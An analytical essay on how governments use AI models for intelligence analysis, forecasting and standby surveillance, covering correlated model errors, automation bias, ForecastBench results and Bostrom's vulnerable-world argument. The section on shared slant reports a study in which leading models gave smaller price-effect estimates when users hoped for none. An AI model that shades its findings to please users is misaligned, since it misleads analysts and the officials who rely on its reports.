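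How often two models accept the same false claim depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is p² + r × p(1 − p). With p at 25%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces this share from 13% to 11%. Keeping r at 0.36 and lowering p to 20% reduces it to under 10%. An agency may therefore gain more from a more accurate checker than from one made by a different developer.

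*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise found that an auditor from another model family was no more independent than one from the same family. In that study, pairing a model that tended not to commit to an answer with one that usually did helped more.

Using diverse models helps if an agency measures their diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models construct their replies to ordinary requests and used the differences to pick panels of five. Those panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned how to combine 15 models gave the most weight to those whose errors were unlike the others', and a model's accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

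All of these tests used questions with known answers, and none used secret reports. Nobody outside the agencies can say what r is for real intelligence desks, so the 0.6 used above is only an illustration.

Agencies could find some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that a convoy left before a ceasefire and that it left afterwards. If two models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. The check misses shared errors when the models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and an analyst is most likely to believe errors of this kind.

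### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have raised doubts. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers deliberately made some recommendations incorrect. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

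In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures are low partly because they count trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for people's backgrounds. They think the cadets' training may explain the gap but can't prove it. The cadets also did better in practice rounds, although the adjustment allows for that.

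Distrust can be just as harmful. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of "algorithm aversion". In their experiment, both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 44% or 45% of trials. That may overstate the problem because, judging by the number of trials, the count seems to include cases where the advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

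The cadets' results are encouraging for military training, but intelligence desks work under different conditions. Every cadet had to answer before seeing the advice. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), making people decide first reduces over-reliance. An analyst whose AI coworker has already drafted a key judgement sees that judgement before forming their own.

An analyst may also need a day to trace a claim about a foreign leader back to the original reports, whereas a cadet can compare a wing with a diagram in seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

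Many experiments on automation bias use people who have little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field, and where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. Professional analysts may well be more careful than people paid a few cents per answer online.

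Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency's model makes errors in 10% of its drafts and analysts catch 80% of them, so 2% of the drafts are published with errors. If the agency buys a better model that makes errors in only 4% of drafts, but analysts relax and catch just 40% of them, the share published with errors rises to 2.4%.

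### How one slant could reach every desk

A bias built into a shared model moves every answer in the same direction, so it can't cancel out the way random mistakes at different desks can.

One possible source is sycophancy, in which a model gives users the conclusion they seem to want. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether this affects data analysis. They built an artificial set of hospital prices in which mergers had raised prices by about 4% on average by the end of the period. They had 14 models analyse it, usually 30 times for each version of the request. One version asked neutrally what effect the mergers had. Another said the user wanted to show that prices had risen, and a third said the user wanted to show that they hadn't.

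Given identical data, leading models at the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, reported a much smaller price rise when the user hoped for none. The models that did best with the neutral request were often the easiest to sway. A user who asks for help showing something is arguably asking for advocacy, which might justify a change of tone or emphasis, but not a different estimate. Vendors have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

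In an agency, this could happen without anyone giving an improper order. If analysts on ten desks know that their director believes sanctions are working, they might each ask a model for evidence that they are. Each would get a slightly more optimistic estimate, and the director would receive ten reports that seemed to confirm the belief. Human analysts also try to please their superiors, but some resist, and a shared model could make their reports more like those of their eager colleagues.

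A slant could also come from an instruction. Whoever runs a model can put standing instructions ahead of every user's question, and the vendor can change the model itself through further training. Suppose the operator instructs the model to treat reports of civilian casualties as unverified unless an allied government confirms them. If ten desks normally flag ten such reports each a month, and the instruction removes three from each desk, the agency loses 30 warnings a month, but each desk could easily attribute its own drop to a quiet month.

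Governments already take an interest in the politics of the models they buy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". According to the summary in AGORA's AI policy database, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers. The order acknowledges technical limits and allows exceptions for national security systems. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo in October 2026 applied the order's aims to the Pentagon's AI purchases.

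The order's defenders can point to this same danger, since the order warns that ideological bias built into a model can make its output less accurate. A government that relies on one model at every desk has good reason to care about that. The passages in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) show that the order applies to the government's own purchases and professes reluctance to regulate what companies sell to everyone else. Any large customer can set standards for what it buys, and a ban on deliberate partisanship is a reasonable standard.

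Critics object that somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because agencies would withhold contracts from companies whose models didn't fit the agencies' definitions. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most destructive ideologies, so a vendor can guess which answers might lose it a contract. A cautious company could then adjust its model more than the order requires, and the change would reach every agency that uses the model.

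Both sides have a point, since a government that can check a model for slant can also use that power to introduce one. The order's wording is fairly even-handed about what developers may build in, but the risk depends on who applies it and whether outsiders can see what changed. Nobody seems to have shown so far that the order has altered an intelligence assessment. The exception for national security systems could spare intelligence agencies some of this political pressure, but it could also leave their models without the order's protection against deliberate slant.

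### Is a human signature enough?

Human approval of the final product, which officials often cite in response to these worries, protects readers to the extent that reviewers have time to check the work. A reviewer who receives 40 AI-assisted drafts in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If it takes an hour to trace a draft's main claims to the original reports, the reviewer can do that for at most eight drafts, leaving no time even to read the other 32, so a signature on those would not be evidence that anyone had checked them.

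Shared errors give reviewers more chances to catch them because they appear in many drafts. If the same false claim appears in drafts at ten desks and each reviewer has a 20% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The agency can then correct the other nine drafts. If the claim is so plausible that each reviewer has only a 2% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does falls to 18%. Reviewers also have to tell each other what they find, or a desk that spots the mistake will correct only its own draft.

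A stronger defence of AI is that human analysts were never as independent as the arithmetic assumes. They go to the same universities, read the same cables and know what their superiors think. The CIA's leaders recently made this case against their predecessors. On 20 February 2026 the agency announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised because they did not meet professional standards and were not "independent of political consideration" (CIA, 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them out of hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed.

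The agency released redacted versions of three of them. They dealt with women's role in white racially motivated extremism (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020). They appeared under three presidents, including Trump in his first term.

If Ratcliffe is right, human authors and reviewers let a slant through for years, so human sign-off is a weak safeguard even without AI. If he is wrong, political appointees were able to discredit sound analysis, so relying on human analysts doesn't protect an agency from political pressure either. The announcement alone isn't enough to settle the question, because it lists topics and standards but no factual error in any of the reports. The 19 reports also weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common bias was.

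Either way, changing 19 published products written by human analysts took two reviews, and the announcement left a public record. An official who changed a model's standing instructions could affect thousands of future drafts in an afternoon, and their readers might never find out. Human analysts can also object, write a dissent or resign if they think an order is dishonest.

Models have an advantage over human analysts in that auditors can give a model the same evidence a hundred times, changing only the country or political party involved, or compare its answers before and after an update. Human analysts would soon notice that they were being tested. But auditors can run these tests only if the agency has kept the old version of the model, the instructions and the prompts, so Pfaff's proposals for labels and logs matter more than they might seem to.

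The agency could also have a few desks work without the model. Suppose two of the ten do, and their errors are independent of each other's and of the model's. The eight desks that still use it, with an r of 0.6, are worth about 1.5 independent opinions, and the other two are worth 2. If a reader weights the two groups properly, the total is 3.5, more than twice what all ten would be worth if they used the model. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two desks without the model would share some blind spots, and they would be slower. But they would give the director an opinion that nobody could change by editing the model's instructions.

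## Projection: forecasts that governments act on

Researchers can measure forecasting better than most of the other work that governments give to AI models, because most forecasts eventually come true or fail. By contrast, officials may never learn whether an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions was right. So far, researchers have mainly measured one simple kind of forecasting question, while ministers often need answers to harder ones.

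### Three questions a minister might ask

A forecast estimates how likely an event is, such as a neighbouring state holding an election by June. A conditional projection estimates what will happen if the government takes a particular action, for instance whether cutting off aid would make the election more likely. A simulation imitates other actors, so an official could ask an artificial version of the neighbour's president how he would respond to the cut.

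Researchers have tested AI models on thousands of ordinary forecasts, but much less on conditional projections. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested models on conditional projections roughly a year earlier. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts and didn't seem to fully understand the questions. Experts told Alexander in November 2026 that models were probably still worse than the best people at conditional projections, and that a new test would be ready in a few months.

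Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister, because governments tend to act when things are already going badly. In an invented example, a defence ministry looks at 100 past border crises to find out whether sending troops makes war more likely.

| | Troops sent | No troops sent |
|---|---|---|
| Tense crises | 12 wars in 30 (40%) | 5 wars in 10 (50%) |
| Calmer crises | 1 war in 10 (10%) | 10 wars in 50 (20%) |
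| All crises | 13 wars in 40 (33%) | 15 wars in 60 (25%) |

In both kinds of crisis, war was less likely when governments sent troops. Troops seem to raise the risk from 25% to 33% in the bottom row only because governments sent them mostly to the tense crises. A forecaster who says "33% if we send troops" is right about how often war follows when troops are sent, but the minister wants to know how sending them would change the risk.

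A model could handle this by forecasting every combination of relevant factors, such as how tense the crisis is and who governs the other state. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but practical for AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. History can't be rerun, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

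Simulated leaders are even harder to check. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency could compare the chatbot's answers with what the real leader later did, but most questions will be about situations that never arise. A war game doesn't help much, since the human players are also guessing what the leader would do. No public test seems to show whether these imitations predict real leaders' decisions.

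### The Brier score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

If an analyst gives a coup an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If the coup happens, and the analyst also gave 30% to a strike and 60% to a resignation that didn't happen, those two forecasts score 0.09 and 0.36, and the average of all three is about 0.16.

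Analysts get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is 70%, an analyst who says 70% will average 0.21 over many such questions, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.25, which is worse.

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many questions. If events have a 70% chance of happening, an analyst who says 60% will average a Brier score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than one who says 70%. With independent questions like these, it would take about 340 before that gap was twice the typical effect of luck. A ministry that mostly cares about coups and wars may not collect that many in a generation.

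### How the models compare with the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to organise. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and half come from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on events.

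*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, found that superforecasters still led AI systems by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. The paper extrapolated that AI systems would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

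Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches the web for each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number.

Later results are consistent with this. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the autumn scores on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to every question scores 50. The typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

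Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the July finding in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single session in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and have answered different questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although research shows that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The comparison also favours the humans in one way. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it sets a single AI system against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members.

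The forecasting site Metaculus keeps its human baseline current by running regular contests between people and bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier, and Good Judgment wrote in July, before the latest results, that the professionals had led every contest by a large margin. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

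Another complaint is that many ForecastBench questions reward looking things up. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes superforecasters who say AI has a built-in advantage on weather, sport and finance but struggles with geopolitics, where data is sparse. The institute agrees that data questions may suit machines, so it drew attention to questions from prediction platforms, where Cassi had become the first system to outrank the superforecasters. Good Judgment replied that some of those are data questions too, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

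The objection that matters most to governments is that models may only be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price from the prediction platform, and one older model's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did worse than they would have by repeating the price. After allowing for the number of tests, none clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices.

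The institute had already disclosed that access to prices helps. It told Dominus that the market is a fair standard for systems that can search the web, because they can look up the price. That is reasonable for a contest, but a general who wants to know whether a secret operation will succeed has no market to consult. When the institute ran its own basic models on platform questions, they scored 68.1 with prices and 51.5 without, hardly better than answering 50% to every question. Those models lacked the tools that Cassi's system has, so 51.5 probably understates what the best systems could do without prices. The result still suggests that a ministry should test a forecaster on the ministry's own questions before trusting a public ranking.

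The best AI systems have therefore about matched the best people on short-term questions with public evidence. They have done worse at forecasting AI itself. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance earlier that year.

### What governments use

Much of the public evidence on government forecasting describes projects and plans, and little of it covers how accurate the forecasts are. In a background note from around the start of 2020, Germany's defence ministry, the BMVg (2020), promised an AI-based system that would collect and sort large amounts of information and show emerging crises on a map. The ministry also works with the Center for Crisis Early Warning at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, an armed forces university. In the university's *Only a sound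 data basis provides good forecasts* (2022), the center's head, Carlo Masala, says the aim is to find early signs of crises that might escalate, not to predict wars.

The Center for Crisis Early Warning held a conference with Germany's foreign ministry in 2025. The centre's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025) describes language models that extract records of past violence from news reports in several languages, and other programs that forecast conflict and migration. The language models mostly supplied data for forecasts. Participants thought such tools could improve decisions but couldn't replace human judgement.

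Ukraine is developing two AI models with NATO, one to forecast where and how the enemy will use drones and one to help plan artillery fire, according to hartpunkt's *Ukraine und NATO entwickeln gemeinsame KI-Lösungen zur Drohnenabwehr und Feuerunterstützung* (2026). Because drone attacks are frequent, the armed forces could check within weeks whether the forecasts were accurate. The European Union is funding a platform that would simulate crises involving several governments or companies, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

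The United States let its public forecasting programme lapse. The think tank RAND ran the platform, on which experts and members of the public forecast events of interest to policymakers. RAND (2025) said the programme aimed to lead the world in forecasting policy questions, but it has since closed. RAND's archive of the platform and its predecessors lists 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts, but only 298 scored questions, fewer than the 340 in the example above. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, had studied an earlier version of the platform alongside Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's internal platform. Its report already discussed how to avoid "backsliding".

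The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that American intelligence agencies try crowd forecasting again, with a new programme that would complement analysts' work without replacing it. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that forecasting would help analysts more if it fitted the structured methods they already use to test their reasoning.

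AI could make forecasting programmes much cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes paying $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. A team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands. He asked whether colds would be half as common by 2040. One company's system gave a probability of 7%, another's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will be able to check these forecasts for years, and the two systems may agree partly because they share errors.

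### When a warning changes what happens

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of riots in a provincial city, and riots would cost £10 million. Sending mediators costs £2 million. If they would halve the risk to 30%, they would prevent £3 million of expected damage and be worth sending. If they would lower it only to 50%, they would prevent £1 million, which is less than they cost. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the conditional projection of how likely riots are if mediators are sent. Researchers have tested such projections far less than forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) makes a similar point about forecasting in general, that people making decisions also need to know why something is likely and what would change it. He works with an AI forecasting company and expects models to be good at answering such follow-up questions.

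The minister sends the mediators and no riots occur. The forecast scores (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. The warning may have been right and the mediators may have prevented the riots, or the city may never have been in danger. Nobody can tell which from this case alone.

Averaging over many cases doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model issues 100 such warnings and the true risk is 60% each time, so 60 cities would have riots if the government did nothing. Mediators prevent half of them, leaving 30. The average Brier score is then 0.30, instead of the 0.24 it would have been without mediation. If a bad model forecast 60% for 100 cities where the true risk was 30%, and the mediators achieved nothing, there would also be 30 riots and a score of 0.30. The two models would have identical records, even though mediation prevented 30 riots in the first case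 and wasted £200 million in the second.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues called a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the events it learns from. They instead let the pattern of events depend on the model in use. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the events that follow from its own use. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model will lead to a stable one, provided that events don't react too strongly to its predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

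For example, suppose the government responds more forcefully to higher forecasts, so the real chance of riots is 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast. A forecast of 60% brings the chance down to 30%. If the developers retrain the model on that result, it forecasts 30%, the government responds less forcefully, and the chance rises to 45%. With further retraining, the forecasts move to 45%, then about 38%, and eventually settle at 40%, where they match the real chance. If the government reacted twice as strongly, so that the chance was 0.6 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 60% and zero forever.

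The stable forecast of 40% is accurate because it leaves a 40% chance of riots, but a forecast of 60% would reduce that chance to 30%. A company that the government pays for accuracy would therefore have a reason to issue the lower forecast, even though it would lead to more riots.

Forecasts can also cause the events they predict. If a model gives a 60% chance that a neighbour will attack, the government may mobilise its army, and the neighbour may attack in response. The forecast then gets a good score of 0.16, even though it helped cause the war. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who warns that the surest way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. She is writing about predictions of individual behaviour, but a state that controls an army or a police force can also force larger events to happen.

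A government could learn more by recording, for each warning, the risk if it does nothing and the risk if it acts. It could also send mediators to only half of the cities, chosen by lot. If 30 of the 50 cities without mediators had riots and 15 of the 50 with them did, the government would know that the warnings were right and that mediators worked. But it would have accepted about 15 riots it could have prevented, and few ministers could defend that when lives were at stake. Sometimes there are only enough mediators for 50 cities anyway, and choosing those cities by lot would then provide the same evidence with little extra harm.

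Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of success in an emergency. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, argued in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) that disaster managers should judge themselves by the harm they avoid. She would count 4,000 deaths as a success if 100,000 people might otherwise have died. But this measure requires an estimate of how much harm would have occurred without the response, and the agency that ran the response has an interest in a high estimate. Kayyem also wants people to remain responsible for the final decision.

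### When only the government has the forecast

A parliament can't easily argue with a policy based on a projection it can't check. Ministers might say that a military operation has a 75% chance of bringing a rival to the negotiating table and, when members ask how they know, answer that a classified model produced the figure from classified data. Alexander thinks people will accept "an 11% chance" more readily from an AI than from a human expert, because they already imagine machines thinking that way. Members might therefore accept the figure without the debate it should prompt.

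Governments once had a similar advantage in budgeting. The US Congress relied heavily on the president's budget office for estimates until 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for the legislature and estimates what proposed laws would cost. Britain instead created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, which makes the government's official economic forecasts independently of ministers and has a legal right to the information it needs.

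In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from its independent forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Investors sold government bonds so quickly that the Bank of England had to step in. The missing forecast was only one of the causes. An independent forecaster is a weak check on a government that can bypass it when its forecasts are unwelcome. A law passed in 2024 lets the OBR assess any major tax or spending plan even if ministers don't ask for it.

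These offices also have a partial answer to the performative problem. The CBO's main projection is conditional on existing laws staying broadly the same. When the office later checks the projection's accuracy, it allows for laws that Congress has passed since. A security forecaster could similarly record what the government did after each warning, although the effect of mediators on a riot is much harder to estimate than the effect of a tax cut on revenue.

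A parliament could try to copy the CBO for security forecasts. Obtaining a model would be easier than the secrecy of government systems suggests, since anyone can buy a forecast for $8. Alexander estimates that ordinary commercial models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because too much of the future depends on chance. If they are right, a parliament could get nearly the same quality from skilled people with simple tools. The results so far fit their prediction, but AI has only just caught up with trained people and may outperform them in the next year or two.

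Secret information gives the executive a more lasting advantage. Suppose parliament's forecaster gives the operation a 40% chance of success and the ministry gives it 75%. Ministers can say, perhaps truthfully, that the difference comes from intercepted messages parliament hasn't seen. Only a forecaster cleared to read the messages could check, and in most countries the executive grants that clearance. The OBR's legal right to information would be the feature most worth copying, but an intelligence service would resist it more than any other.

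The government also chooses which questions to ask. A ministry can ask its model whether an operation will succeed without asking whether it will cause a refugee crisis. An independent office would need the power to put its own questions to the government's system, and preferably to run a second system from another supplier.

### How scored forecasts could hold governments to account

Recorded forecasts could also make governments easier to hold to account, because officials now rarely give numbers. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that phrases such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and that senior experts have little reason to be more exact because they have reputations to lose. An official who calls success "a distinct possibility" can claim to have predicted it if the operation succeeds, or to have warned against the operation if it fails. If the official instead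 gives a 75% chance of success, the forecast would have a Brier score of 0.56 after a failure, and anyone could add that score to the record.

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, from an American group that wants foreign policy to rely more on evidence, argues that every policy proposal is a prediction. On that view a minister who proposes sanctions is already forecasting that they will work, and writing down a probability only makes the forecast visible. AI makes this practical for thousands of decisions that nobody would have paid a human panel to assess. Harford also cites research by Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised. That benefit depends on people doing the forecasting themselves, so a parliament that merely bought the numbers might lose it.

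A government's forecasting record can mislead if the government chooses which forecasts to include. A ministry that makes 90 easy forecasts, each scoring 0.01, and ten important ones, each scoring 0.40, will average about 0.05. That looks better than any superforecaster's average, even though the ministry did worse than a coin toss on the ten important questions. To prevent this, an outside body would have to choose some of the questions and compare the ministry's scores with those of other forecasters on the same questions.

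Forecasts that must be secret at first could still be published later. A ministry could give them to the national auditor before an operation begins, along with the reasons and the projected effect of doing nothing. The auditor could publish them five years later, when they would be much less useful to an enemy. Voters might have replaced the ministers by then, but the officials who made the forecasts would often still be in their jobs, and the next government would know how far to trust them.

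## Standby capability: surveillance and defence held in reserve

A warning of riots or an attack is most useful to a government that can respond at once, so governments have a reason to build powers of surveillance and force before they need them. Supporters argue that a state that waits for an emergency will start too late. Critics point out that whoever takes office next will inherit these powers.

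### Built, idle and one order away

A standby capability is a system that is already built, mostly idle and ready to start on an order. This excludes surveillance in daily use, such as speed cameras. Drivers know about these because the fines arrive, and they can complain or go to court. The definition also excludes systems that are only technically possible. Any rich state could put a camera in every home, but it would first have to find the money, buy the cameras and get into the homes to install them.

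The risk depends on whether the order takes effect before anyone outside the government can react. If a court needs three weeks to hear an urgent case, a system that starts within a day will have run for 20 days before a judge considers it. If the system first had to be built, and that took three years, the court, parliament and probably the voters would have a chance to stop it before it started.

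| System | Built? | Idle? | What turns it on | Standby? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | Yes | No | Already on | No, it is in daily use |
| A camera in every home | No | – | Years of construction | No, it is only possible |
| Stored messages that nobody reads | Yes | The reading is, the collecting isn't | An order to search | Yes, for reading |
| Street cameras without face search | Partly | Yes, for faces | New software, perhaps new cameras | Depends how long that takes |
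| Cyber defence that waits for an attack | Yes | The response is, the monitoring isn't | A rule written in advance | Yes, for the response |

*The NSA Is Building the Country's Biggest Spy Center* (Bamford, 2012) described a $2 billion data centre that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, was building in Utah. According to a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the centre was meant partly to store the complete contents of emails, phone calls and internet searches. If Bamford was right, the agency was collecting communications every day, but its power to read any particular person's messages was on standby. Whether storage alone invades privacy is a separate question for surveillance law.

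The street cameras are harder to classify. The city has a standby capability, perhaps without knowing it, if the cameras are sharp enough to recognise faces, the police hold everyone's passport photograph, and the supplier can add face search remotely over a weekend. If their images are too blurred and the cameras would take two years to replace, face search is only a possibility.

The cyber defence meets the definition, but no official gives an order when the attack comes. Somebody gave that order months earlier by writing the rule that defines an attack and how the system should respond.

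### Bostrom's case for being ready

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument for building surveillance in advance. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

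His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with each other. "Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The part of his argument that concerns surveillance runs as follows:

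1. Some future technology may let individuals or small groups cause mass death.
2. Once the knowledge has spread, only near-total monitoring could stop them all in time.
3. Such monitoring takes years to build, but the warning might last only hours or days.
4. States would therefore need to have the capacity ready beforehand.

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that before physicists worked it out. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a bomb whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

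The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The record so far supports his doubt, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is believed to have one. But that record can't show that the next dangerous invention will be equally hard to make. It is hard to deny that such a technology *may* arrive, but the mere possibility doesn't justify much by itself. Bostrom accepts that the argument for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

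He then argues that milder remedies would fail. Secrets leak, or somebody else rediscovers them. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a given technology would require. Halving helps only if the number required lies between the old and new totals. On a scale of powers of ten, a halving covers 0.3 of a step. If the number required could lie anywhere along three to six steps, the risk falls by between 10% (0.3/3) and 5% (0.3/6).

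The same arithmetic applies to monitoring, however. A system that stops 99.9% of 8,000 attackers misses eight. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities but perhaps not eight engineered pandemics. For even odds of stopping all 8,000, the system would need about a 99.991% chance of stopping each one.

Bostrom illustrates such a system with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers watch whatever looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 people, or about a hundred for each of the 8,000 attackers. Bostrom thinks the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every attacker after a few great cities had been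 destroyed.

Narrower monitoring would often be enough. If a weapon requires a rare machine, a state can monitor those machines instead of the whole population. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. Universal monitoring is necessary only if the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. So someone can accept that a dangerous technology may arrive and still reject universal monitoring, if they expect the technology to require something rare enough to monitor.

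Bostrom notes that everyone accepted the danger of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A state that waited to build a surveillance system until a blogger had posted instructions for making a plague would be far too late. He therefore considers building the system in advance but at first keeping its use far below full capacity.

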